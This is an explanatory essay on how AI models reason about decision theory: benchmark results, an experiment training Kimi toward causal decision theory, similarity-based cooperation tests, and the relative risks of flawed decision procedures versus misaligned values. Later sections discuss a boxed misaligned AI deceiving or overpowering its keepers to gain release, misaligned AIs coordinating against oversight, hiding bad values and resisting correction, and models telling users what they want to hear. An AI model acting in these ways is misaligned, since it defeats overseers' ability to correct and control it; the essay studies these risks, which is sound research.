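Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built the Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench) to test how models reason about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability, for example by asking what an EDT agent would do in a given situation. Such a question has a correct answer even if people disagree about whether EDT is right. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends taking one box. Epoch AI leaves these out of its scores because they have no objectively correct answers. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right.

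*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions right, missing about eight. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and Emery Cooper independently checked them all, so they expect a perfect model to score at or very near 100%.

The best models therefore rarely misapply CDT or EDT when the problem is described clearly, but they may still be poor at choosing between the theories. Cooper and colleagues combine DTBench with two other benchmarks. One compares models' ratings of arguments, some of them about decision theory, with ratings by human experts. The other checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example whether it ever calls "A and B" more probable than A alone. Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined score in August 2026, at 73.6, while the researchers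 estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. Most of the gap comes from the other two benchmarks, since the best models already score close to the maximum on DTBench, and a model needs to judge arguments well to decide which theory is right.

### Stronger models lean away from CDT

When Oesterheld and other researchers introduced DTBench in December 2024, they reported that models with better capability scores were more likely to recommend taking one box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability. Those models are now out of date, but the pattern has continued. Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the attitudes of more capable models were "more favorable to EDT".

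In later DTBench results, the correlation between capability and preference for EDT over CDT is about 0.8 across all the models tested, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It is 0.55 among OpenAI's models and 0.97 among Anthropic's. These correlations do not establish that better reasoning leads models away from CDT. Among Anthropic's flagship models, the preference follows release date as closely as it follows capability, so anything else that changed between releases might explain it.

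One possibility is that all models have the same mild bias towards EDT, and stronger models express it with fewer mistakes. The makers tested this by controlling for how well each model understood a particular scenario. Even then, models with better overall scores favoured EDT more in that scenario, so this explanation is incomplete at best. Differences in training text are another possible explanation. Users of LessWrong, an internet forum where Yudkowsky and others have long discussed these problems, mostly favour one-boxing. A company that trained on more of the forum's text, or on the output of a model that had learned from it, might produce models that favour one-boxing too. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing what text the companies used.

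The attitude questions also give little evidence about which alternative to CDT a model prefers, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of them. Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and judged that EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so the model departed from both. One of these 13 resembles the smoking lesion. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, although FDT recommends smoking, as does EDT for an agent who can notice her craving. Ordinary EDT and updateless choice give different answers on only two of the 17 questions.

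Cooper left out 16 other questions because the answers depend on more than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's training method will produce an agent that behaves more like a CDT agent, and the question is whether the assistant has a duty to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no every time. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but a model could give it for reasons that have nothing to do with CDT.

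When asked directly, the leading models tend to choose FDT or something close to it. In the tests behind *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 answers. Their agreement still leaves some cases unsettled, because it is unclear what FDT recommends when the other party is an earlier version of the model or a competitor's similar product.

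### One box, but smoking too

In an informal test in early 2026, a user asked seven models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. Four were American (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). All seven said they would take one box. The user then asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer, and the other six said they would smoke, all confidently except Kimi.

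A CDT agent would smoke and take both boxes. On the usual account, an EDT agent would take one box and not smoke. The models' answers therefore match FDT, but they also match EDT if the agent can notice her craving. A model might also give these answers without applying any theory, because it had learned which ones were popular in its training text.

In a follow-up question, the user replaced the $1,000,000 prize with $1,001, only a dollar more than the guaranteed $1,000. EDT then recommends taking one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, while Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still took one.

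Taking one box is reasonable if the predictor is never wrong, since it yields $1,001 rather than $1,000, and Claude gave roughly this argument. But Grok calculated that one box was worth about $990 and both boxes about $1,010, and took one box anyway. With those numbers, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both. Grok seems to have treated one-boxing as the right answer to Newcomb's problem whatever the payoffs.

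Another user found that Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when the question was worded in the usual way, but took one box when the prompt said to ignore the consensus among philosophers. The same model preferred FDT 100 times out of 100. The user's result is informal, but it suggests that the theory a model endorses does not reliably predict its choice, even in the puzzle that FDT's supporters discuss most.

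### How training can reward CDT

Training could also push models the other way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to do more of whatever earned a high reward, and the decision theory this encourages depends partly on how the developer calculates the reward. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) imagines an overseer who scores an agent after it chooses. He considers two versions of Newcomb's problem, and in both the predictor might be right 90% of the time.

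In one version, the overseer sees how much money the agent received and bases the score on that. The agent's choice then depends on its own decision theory. An agent that uses EDT to maximise its score takes one box, and one that uses CDT takes both.

In the other version, the money goes into a hidden investment, so the overseer has to estimate the payoff from the agent's choice. If she uses EDT's formula, she scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. Even a CDT agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score. If she uses CDT's formula, taking both boxes always scores 1,000 more, and even an EDT agent takes both.

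An overseer who believes in CDT agrees that, once the agent has acted, EDT's formula gives the most accurate estimate of what it received. But if she scores the agent by that estimate, she teaches it to take one box, which she considers irrational. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already understands its situation and follows either CDT or EDT. He does not say which theory describes actual learning algorithms.

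In 2021, Bell and colleagues studied actual learning methods in environments where the reward depends on both the act and the learner's policy, meaning its overall tendency to choose each act. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each act brings and mostly chooses the act with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if its acts still look best given the rewards that the policy brings about. According to Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Bell and colleagues showed that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, and may never reach the best one.

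Suppose a value-based learner plays Newcomb's problem many times. The predictor knows the learner's policy but cannot foresee individual choices, so she fills the opaque box with the same probability that the learner takes only that box.

| How often the learner takes one box | Average from one box | Average from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
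| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| Never | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in every row, so the learner does it more and more often until it never takes one box. It doesn't switch back, because occasionally trying one box earns nothing. Its estimates are accurate throughout, but it makes $1,000 a round, when a policy of always taking one box would have made $1,000,000.

If the predictor instead foresaw each individual choice, taking one box would earn $1,000,000 and taking both would earn $1,000, so the same learner would learn to take one box. The same learning method can therefore produce behaviour that looks like CDT or EDT, depending on what the predictor knows.

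Developers could instead use a method that compares whole policies. Aryal and colleagues built a small learner that chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the possibilities it considers, and it found the best policy in Newcomb's problem. It handles only simple one-step problems with a few outcomes, so it is far from a method for training language models.

### Training Kimi on prisoner's dilemmas

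The Kimi note tests this kind of effect on a real language model. In one training prompt, two vendors at a one-day fair must each either hold or slash their price, and both vendors are instances of the same model with the same prompt. The payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

In a sample answer from the first training step, Kimi began by arguing that slashing its price was better whatever the other vendor did. It then reasoned that a copy reading the same prompt would reach the same conclusion, so it held its price. It assumed that two copies would almost always give identical answers, which overlooks the random sampling behind the variance rule.

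At each training step, Kimi gave 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. The table shows the effect of this training.

| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | | 1 |
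| 15 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | | 0 | 0 |

Whenever a group's answers are mixed, defectors score above the group average and cooperators below it, so training favours defection. The average falls from 1 to 0 as defection spreads, but the training method subtracts the average before it changes the model. The model therefore doesn't change when everyone in a group cooperates and earns 1, or when everyone defects and earns 0.

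The researchers trained Kimi on concrete games until its behaviour stopped changing, which took 70 steps and about 36,000 answers. The training also changed its opinions about abstract philosophy. When they asked it an open question 1,000 times about which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. On 24 of DTBench's attitude questions, Kimi moved from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it moved the other way. The net change of 22 is about 32% of the questions on which it had originally sided with EDT alone.

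Kimi's new opinions were inconsistent. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But it never agreed, before or after, that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, although writers there usually recommend cooperating. In its written reasoning on that question, Kimi tended to end up supporting cooperation. When a question mentioned that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users, Kimi sided with CDT in 12% of answers before training and 25% after.

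The researchers chose a setting where the effect would be easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train commercial models on games this close to a prisoner's dilemma with a copy. Other multi-agent training might have a similar effect, and companies may do far more of it, but the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and less regular. Companies may also be able to reverse the effect easily by training models to have the attitudes they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still prefer FDT every time, so any such training they received has not made them say they favour CDT.

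### Signals of similarity

Kimi's training prompts described an exact copy, but AI agents will often deal with systems that are similar but not identical to them. Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models use information about similarity. They told each model what percentage similar it was to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but not how this was measured. They collected ten answers at each level.

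| Model | Response as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defects at 0%, and starts cooperating every time somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates in 70% of answers when similarity is 80%, and never above that |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level, and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

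When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected almost every time. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour is hard to explain with any of the theories, since a player that is 100% similar gives more reason to cooperate than one that is 80% similar.

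For the other models, the right threshold depends on what the percentage means. If a score of s means that the other player makes the same choice with probability s and the opposite choice otherwise, EDT's threshold at the usual payoffs is 75%, as for any imperfect copy. Kundu and colleagues found that the models more often assumed that a player who did not match would defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s − 1 and defecting 0, so the threshold is 50%. When the researchers changed the payoffs, the models' choices shifted roughly as these calculations predict.

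Similarity helped much less in a game with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues' formal model suggests why. Each player in the model assumes that any other player will follow a change in their strategy with a probability equal to the similarity score. Exact copies would then settle on the strategy that is best for all of them. At 95% similarity, two players could fall short of that result by up to 5% of the difference between the game's best and worst payoffs. Five players could fall short by up to 19%, because the chance that all four others follow is only 81%.

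The researchers also used another AI model to sort the reasons the models wrote down into 17 types. The models' own payoffs were an important reason throughout, and concern for the group's total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that the two players would reason alike became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers. Most of the cooperation therefore seems to come from a belief that cooperating leads to a higher payoff for the model itself, which an EDT or FDT agent would also believe in this game. However, written reasoning may not show how a model reached its choice.

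The models were much worse at judging whether to trust a score. In later experiments, Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from the models' answers to existing benchmarks on subjects such as moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge and personality. The subject made little or no difference to how much the models cooperated. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some cases when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the models read each other's reasoning and judged similarity for themselves, they consistently rated each other highly similar and cooperated more reliably.

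For an EDT agent, a similarity score matters only as evidence of what the other player will do in this game. Agreement about science questions is weak evidence of that, and a random number is no evidence at all. A model that cooperates whenever it sees a high score would also lose 1 to any defector who could forge a high score, and the defector would gain 2. The AI that treated every system with a similar writing style as its copy made the same mistake.

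### Behaviour in deployment

Researchers have good measurements of which decision theories models endorse and fairly good measurements of how models behave in stated puzzles, but no comparable measurements of how they behave in deployment. In the prompt about the fair, the model learns the payoffs and that the other vendor has the same weights and instructions. A real purchasing agent would see only prices and messages. It would have to work out whether the seller was a copy, whether the copy had similar instructions, and whether any of this affected what it should offer.

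Records of agents at work, such as those from the Hugging Face attack, would not fill this gap, because agents that can message each other often have reason to cooperate under all three theories. Researchers could instead give two instances of a model separate tasks in which each can help the other at a small loss to itself, with no way to communicate and no prospect of meeting again. Some instances would learn from documents in the task that the other agent was a copy, and others that it was a different company's model. If the model helped its copies more often, and the researchers could rule out a preference for its own kind, that would be evidence that it was not following CDT. They would also have to hide the experiment's purpose, because a model that recognised a prisoner's dilemma might give the answer it had learned from discussions of the puzzle.

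Existing measurements are close to what matters when people ask a model for advice, such as whether to pay a blackmailer or how to design another AI's bargaining rules, because researchers have been collecting answers of this kind. But a model that sets prices or negotiates contracts may never state a view about Newcomb's problem, and any view it did state would be only weak evidence of how it acts.

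## How large and how likely the harms are, compared with mistaken values

Nobody has measured which decision theory AI systems follow in deployment, so estimates of the harm a flawed one could do depend on argument. People usually compare this harm with that of value misalignment, the more familiar worry about advanced AI. An AI could have either fault without the other.

| | Sound decision procedure | Flawed decision procedure |
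|---|---|---|
| Good values | People get most of what the AI could achieve for them, though its bargains with other AIs can still fail | People do well wherever the theories agree, but the AI may pay blackmailers, bargain badly or miss chances to cooperate |
| Bad values | The AI pursues goals that people reject, and loses little to its rivals | The AI pursues goals that people reject, and wastes some of its resources |

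Suppose a powerful AI controls 100 units of resources. If it has good values but loses 10 units to better bargainers because its decision procedure is flawed, it still spends 90 on things people want. If it has bad values and a sound procedure, it spends all 100 on things they don't want. Giving the AI with bad values a flawed procedure would help people only if the resources it lost went to someone with better values.

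A flawed decision procedure can make a misaligned AI more dangerous to bystanders. Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that capable AIs might fail to avoid conflicts that harm them, and that some conflicts that harm people might not harm the AIs. Two misaligned AIs fighting over a region might each lose little, because they can rebuild, while the people who live there lose everything. Preventing such fights could be worthwhile even if nobody gives the AIs good values, because some outcomes are worse than extinction.

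### A sounder procedure in an AI with bad values

A better decision theory helps an AI achieve its goals, whatever they are. It would make an AI with the wrong goals harder to exploit and help it gain more from each bargain. Misaligned AIs with better decision theories might also coordinate better against human oversight.

Some people hope that a misaligned AI would leave humanity a share of the universe if it followed FDT, because FDT agents cooperate in cases where CDT agents do not. Soares argues that they misunderstand why FDT agents cooperate. An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. If someone fills both boxes without making a forecast, the agent takes both. It also defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move will be the same whatever the agent does.

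Suppose people have locked up a misaligned AI and offer to release it in return for half the universe. The AI is in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker, with a driver who asks for half the value of the rescue. Keeping the deal is better for the AI only if the people are less than half as likely to release an AI that would break the deal as one that would keep it. If they predict both kinds of AI equally accurately, they have to be right more than two thirds of the time.

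Soares imagines keepers who cannot read the AI's mind and guess that, if released, it is 50% likely to give them half the universe. They release it because that chance is better than their other options. They would have released it even if it planned to cheat, so the AI gains nothing by sharing and keeps everything.

Asking for less makes the bargain easier for the AI to accept. Soares estimates that a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources that anyone starting from Earth could reach, so an AI would give one up if its promise raised its chance of release by even a tiny proportion. In the least certain part of his argument, Soares guesses that a superintelligence could still become sure enough that its keepers had been looking at the wrong features of its mind. It would need evidence about as strong as correctly calling 80 coin tosses in a row.

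Soares expects a real superintelligence to manipulate or overpower its keepers before any bargaining. He adds that people who understood an AI's mind well enough to check whether it would keep a promise could probably build an AI with good values instead. He also thinks threatening the AI would fail, because an FDT agent has no reason to give in to threats made only in the hope that it will.

Soares's main point seems right, since nothing in functional decision theory makes an agent care about anyone else. Training might still give an AI some kindness as part of its values, though Soares considers that a false hope. His argument also applies less to early AI systems, which might be easier to test and too weak to overpower the people overseeing them.

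### Whether an aligned CDT superintelligence would be good enough

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Michael Cohen estimated a greater than 99% chance that building an aligned superintelligence that followed CDT would produce an "existential win", meaning a secure long-term future for humanity. He knew that such an AI would soon rewrite itself, and he trusted the result. He suggested that researchers spend less time on decision theory and more on problems such as giving an AI goals about the outside world that still make sense in new situations.

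Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thinks the first very capable AI should do a limited job that stops someone else from destroying the world with a misaligned AI a few months later. He wrote that a CDT agent could plausibly do that job if it thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely rewrite itself. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, such as an AI that works out what humanity would want on reflection and carries it out. Such an AI might meet agents that could predict it and take almost everything in each bargain, and its successor, Son-of-CDT, would have the same weakness.

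Cohen replied that the first superintelligence could prevent anyone from building a rival. He also argued that an AI has secured humanity's future only if it can keep dangerous challengers from ever appearing, and that an AI that can do this gains nothing from a different decision theory.

Cohen's reply is strong if one AI gets far ahead of the others. It is weaker if several companies reach the same level within months of each other, because their systems may have to bargain before any of them can stop the rest. It also does not cover agents that an AI on Earth could never stop, such as distant alien civilisations. An AI could be safe from every rival and still miss out on cooperating with them.

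Yudkowsky also argued that developers should study decision theory even if they plan to build a limited CDT system, because they need to know what kinds of thinking would lead it astray so they can prevent them. He compared building such a system to choosing a simple sorting program because it is easier to debug. He said he would trust that choice more from a programmer who also understood the complicated alternative.

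A developer could also avoid CDT and still get decision theory wrong. Wei Dai, an early proponent of updateless choice, worries less about an AI that settles on CDT or Son-of-CDT than about subtler mistakes. For example, an AI might simulate another agent for too long while working out how to bargain. The other agent then has an incentive to commit to accepting only deals that favour it, because it knows the AI will see the commitment. Ideally, Dai would like AI systems to solve decision theory themselves by doing good philosophy. In 2012, Yudkowsky called that approach very unreliable. He doubted that people could know a program would answer a philosophical question correctly if they had no idea how to answer it themselves.

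DiGiovanni's position is between Cohen's and Yudkowsky's. He expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. One reason he gives in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* is that an AI might become powerful enough to enter high-stakes bargaining before it is good at bargaining. He also points out that skill at solving problems alone does not guarantee skill at handling commitment races, which general training may rarely cover. Developers may need to start early on ways for AIs to make believable promises to each other, which might otherwise not be ready in time.

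The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) is also relevant to Cohen's claim. It argues that an AI can be intent-aligned, meaning that it is trying to do what its operators want, and still cause "unendorsed conflict", which is conflict that results from decisions none of the AIs' operators would approve of after careful reflection. This could happen if the AI lacks the skills needed for cooperation or misunderstands its operators' preferences about risk and compromise. The AI could ask its operators first, but this helps only if there is time and they understand the problem.

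### Threats that someone carries out

The most serious harm researchers connect with bad decision procedures is suffering on a vast scale, or s-risk. *Factors of extortion scenarios* classifies threats as an "agential" s-risk because an agent would cause the suffering deliberately.

A threatener does best by threatening whatever the target cares about most. Against an AI that wants only paperclips, that means threatening to destroy paperclips, which hurts nobody, but against an AI that cares about people, the threatener can threaten to make people suffer. The worst outcomes might therefore involve an AI that has good values but handles threats badly, and they could be worse than the result of a misaligned AI that nobody threatens.

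An AI that faces a threat can make a mistake by giving in or by refusing. Refusing is better only if it makes threats rare enough, and the greater the threatened damage, the rarer they have to become. An AI that refuses on principle could therefore bring about the worst outcome if someone threatens to make huge numbers of people suffer, wrongly expecting it to give in.

Several threateners might also target the same AI, each making a worse threat than the last to get paid first. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this a "threat auction", in which the target cannot pay everybody and some threateners may carry out their threats. The author tentatively thinks such auctions would not work well, because a target that expects many demands has more reason to refuse all of them.

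Other considerations make threats less likely to be carried out. A threat against something that many powerful agents value gives all of them a reason to retaliate. Most agents would also benefit if threats were rare, since threats do more harm than good on average. But each agent would prefer that others do the work of discouraging threats, so agents may do too little of it.

Some decision theories also give agents a reason not to make threats. Suppose an agent believes that similar agents will make the same decision as it does, and that it is equally likely to end up in Alice's position or Bob's in the earlier blackmail example. When Bob pays Alice $1,000, her gain cancels his loss. But if one target in ten refuses and Alice carries out the threat each time, threatening earns her $850 on average and costs the target $1,900. The agent therefore expects to lose $525 on average across the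 two positions, so it decides not to make such threats. A CDT agent that already knows it is in Alice's position doesn't have this reason to refrain, because it counts only the $850 gain.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), cannot bind itself and has no reputation to protect would drop a threat once the target refused. An updateless agent might carry the threat out if being known to do so had looked profitable beforehand. Replacing CDT with updateless choice could therefore reduce threats between agents that think alike but make threats against everyone else more dangerous.

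### Missed cooperation with distant agents

A CDT agent may also miss gains without ever noticing. The universe may be very large or even infinite, and may contain many agents that nobody on Earth can ever reach or hear from. If some of them reason much as an AI on Earth does, the AI's choice is evidence about theirs. Supporters of evidential cooperation in large worlds suggest that the AI should give some weight to what these agents want, because similar agents will then probably do the same for the AI's goals.

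Oesterheld illustrates the reasoning with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply without consulting each other. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and replying D gives the person replying $5. Each person gets $38 if everyone replies C and $5 if everyone replies D. A CDT agent replies D because its reply cannot affect what the others reply.

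For an EDT agent, the answer depends on how much evidence its own reply gives about the others' replies. Let d be how much more likely each of the others is to reply C if the agent replies C than if it doesn't.

Reply C if 19 × $2 × d is greater than $5, which means d > 13%

With a million other players instead of 19, d only has to exceed 0.00025% in the same calculation. A large universe matters to supporters of the idea because even a very weak correlation could justify cooperation if there are enough other agents. Some researchers have argued for this reason that handling such cases correctly may be even more important than giving an AI the correct goals.

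The argument has several weak points. The AI would have to know roughly what distant agents value, though it can't ask them or simulate them in much detail, and decide which of them are similar enough to count. The same huge numbers that make cooperation attractive also magnify every mistake. Suppose an AI gives a 10% chance to the view that its choices matter in this way. If they do, a certain act is worth between −500 and 1,000, and if they don't, it is worth 1. The act's expected value is then between about −49 and 101, so the AI cannot tell whether it is good or bad.

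A CDT agent would not recover these gains by improving itself, because Son-of-CDT also ignores distant agents. Commercial pressure may not help either. In comments on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, one reader argued that companies have every incentive to make their AIs act like Son-of-CDT, but no incentive to make them reason well about decision theory beyond that. Another replied that training copies of a model to cooperate would probably also push the model towards EDT or FDT, because those are the main theories it has learned that recommend cooperating.

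### How the two risks differ

Mistaken values can affect almost anything an AI does when nobody is directing it closely. A flawed decision theory matters only when decision theories recommend different actions, and DiGiovanni thinks this happens much less often than many people claim. Such cases may become more common as companies run many instances of the same system. The researchers who trained Kimi suggest that AI agents following causal decision theory might be more likely to get into "turf wars" inside a company, which could weaken the company's security. Harms like these would be more frequent than a clash between superintelligences, but much smaller.

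Mistaken values and a flawed decision theory are hard to detect for different reasons. An AI with bad values has a motive to hide them if it understands that people would otherwise change it. An AI with good values and a flawed decision theory has no such motive, and developers can ask it about its reasoning or test it on puzzles, as they already do. But the flaw doesn't show up in ordinary work, and the AI may not regard it as a flaw. Its answers may also mislead. One reader of the Kimi note suspected that models say they prefer FDT because people who bring up such an obscure theory usually like it, and models have learned to say what users want to hear.

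Developers can easily correct mistaken values or a flawed decision theory while an AI is under their control, but may find it difficult afterwards. An AI with bad values would usually resist having them changed, since it would then get less of what it currently wants. An AI with good values has much less reason to resist changes to its decision procedure, but it might object to some of them. For example, a CDT agent would pay to avoid committing to refuse a blackmailer who had its old code. It could also be impossible to recover resources the AI has handed over or undo commitments it has made.

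People disagree about whether more intelligence would correct a flawed decision theory. In an online debate about why early AI safety researchers worked on decision theory, one participant expected very intelligent agents to converge a good deal, and compared decision theories to people's starting beliefs, which evidence brings into agreement only under certain conditions. Another, who shared Yudkowsky's view that decision theories resemble goals, suggested training AIs to avoid acts that depend on a theory people might reject after reflection, and to help people work out which theory is right. This would leave more time to correct mistakes, but it would also make an AI slower to act when a rival was about to commit to a course of action.

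Mistaken values and a flawed decision theory differ most in the conditions under which they cause harm. An AI with bad values could do enormous damage even if it were the only powerful AI in the world. The exploitation, extortion and failed bargains that a flawed decision theory could lead to all require another party who can predict the AI or threaten something it values. That party could be a person who has stolen the AI's code, but a person has much less power to exploit a superintelligence than another superintelligence does. Missed cooperation with distant agents is the exception, because it does not depend on how many AIs there are on Earth.

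### Published estimates

There seem to be no published estimates of the chance that a flawed decision theory will cause a catastrophe, or of the chance of catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have nonetheless regarded such conflict as the most worrying cause of large-scale suffering.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has collected estimates of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe from people working in AI safety. Many of them said their figure changed from day to day, was still in development, or was very rough. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes such figures, known as "p(doom)", as gut feelings. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

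Researchers also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. In an older study, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a quarter of the researchers put the likelihood of a scenario labelled "Superintelligence" at 5% or less, and another quarter at 20% or more. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). They also gave substantial weight to scenarios that the survey did not list. These figures do not distinguish bad values from bad decision procedures, so they cannot be used to compare the two.

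### A rough calculation

Without published figures, one can at least work out which disagreements matter most. The expected loss from a flawed decision theory is roughly:

Chance that a high-stakes case separates the theories × chance that the AI makes a mistake in it and nobody corrects this in time × share of the future's value that the mistake destroys

The table shows this calculation for two invented sets of numbers. Someone might choose Illustration A if they expected one AI to get far ahead and fix most of its own flaws, or Illustration B if they expected several powerful AIs that could predict each other.

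| | Illustration A | Illustration B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high-stakes case | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Chance of an uncorrected mistake | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Share of value lost | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| Expected loss | 0.05% | 10% | 200 |

The largest part of the gap comes from the chance that a high-stakes case arises. Changing only this figure in Illustration A to 50% would give an expected loss of 0.5%. Changing only the share of value lost would give 0.4%, and changing only the chance of an uncorrected mistake would give 0.125%. With these numbers, whether an AI would ever meet a rival capable of exploiting the flaw matters more than whether it would repair its own decision theory.

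Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI ends up with bad values that nobody corrects, and that this outcome would destroy 90% of the future's value. The expected loss from bad values is then 18%. A flawed decision theory adds to this mainly in the other 80% of cases, where the AI's values are good, so the expected loss from it is 0.04% in Illustration A and 8% in Illustration B. The expected loss from bad values is therefore 450 times as large as the loss from a flawed decision theory in A, and a little over twice as large in B.

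The worst cases could reverse this order, because a future full of suffering is worse than one with no value at all. If 1% of uncorrected mistakes led to outcomes 100 times as bad as losing everything, the expected loss from a flawed decision theory in Illustration B would rise from 8% to about 28%, which is more than the 18% from bad values. In Illustration A, it would rise only to about 0.8%. The result for B depends on the 1% and the factor of 100, which are guesses with almost no evidence behind them. It also assumes that bad values would not lead to equally terrible outcomes, although they might if misaligned AIs came into conflict.

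The same numbers show when it is worth repairing an AI's decision procedure before knowing whether its values are good. Excluding the worst cases, total expected loss is 26% in Illustration B and 18.04% in Illustration A. Suppose a repair removed all the loss from the flawed procedure, but made a misaligned AI more effective and so raised the chance of uncorrected bad values above 20%. The repair would be worthwhile as long as that chance stayed below about 29% in Illustration B, or about 20.04% in Illustration A.
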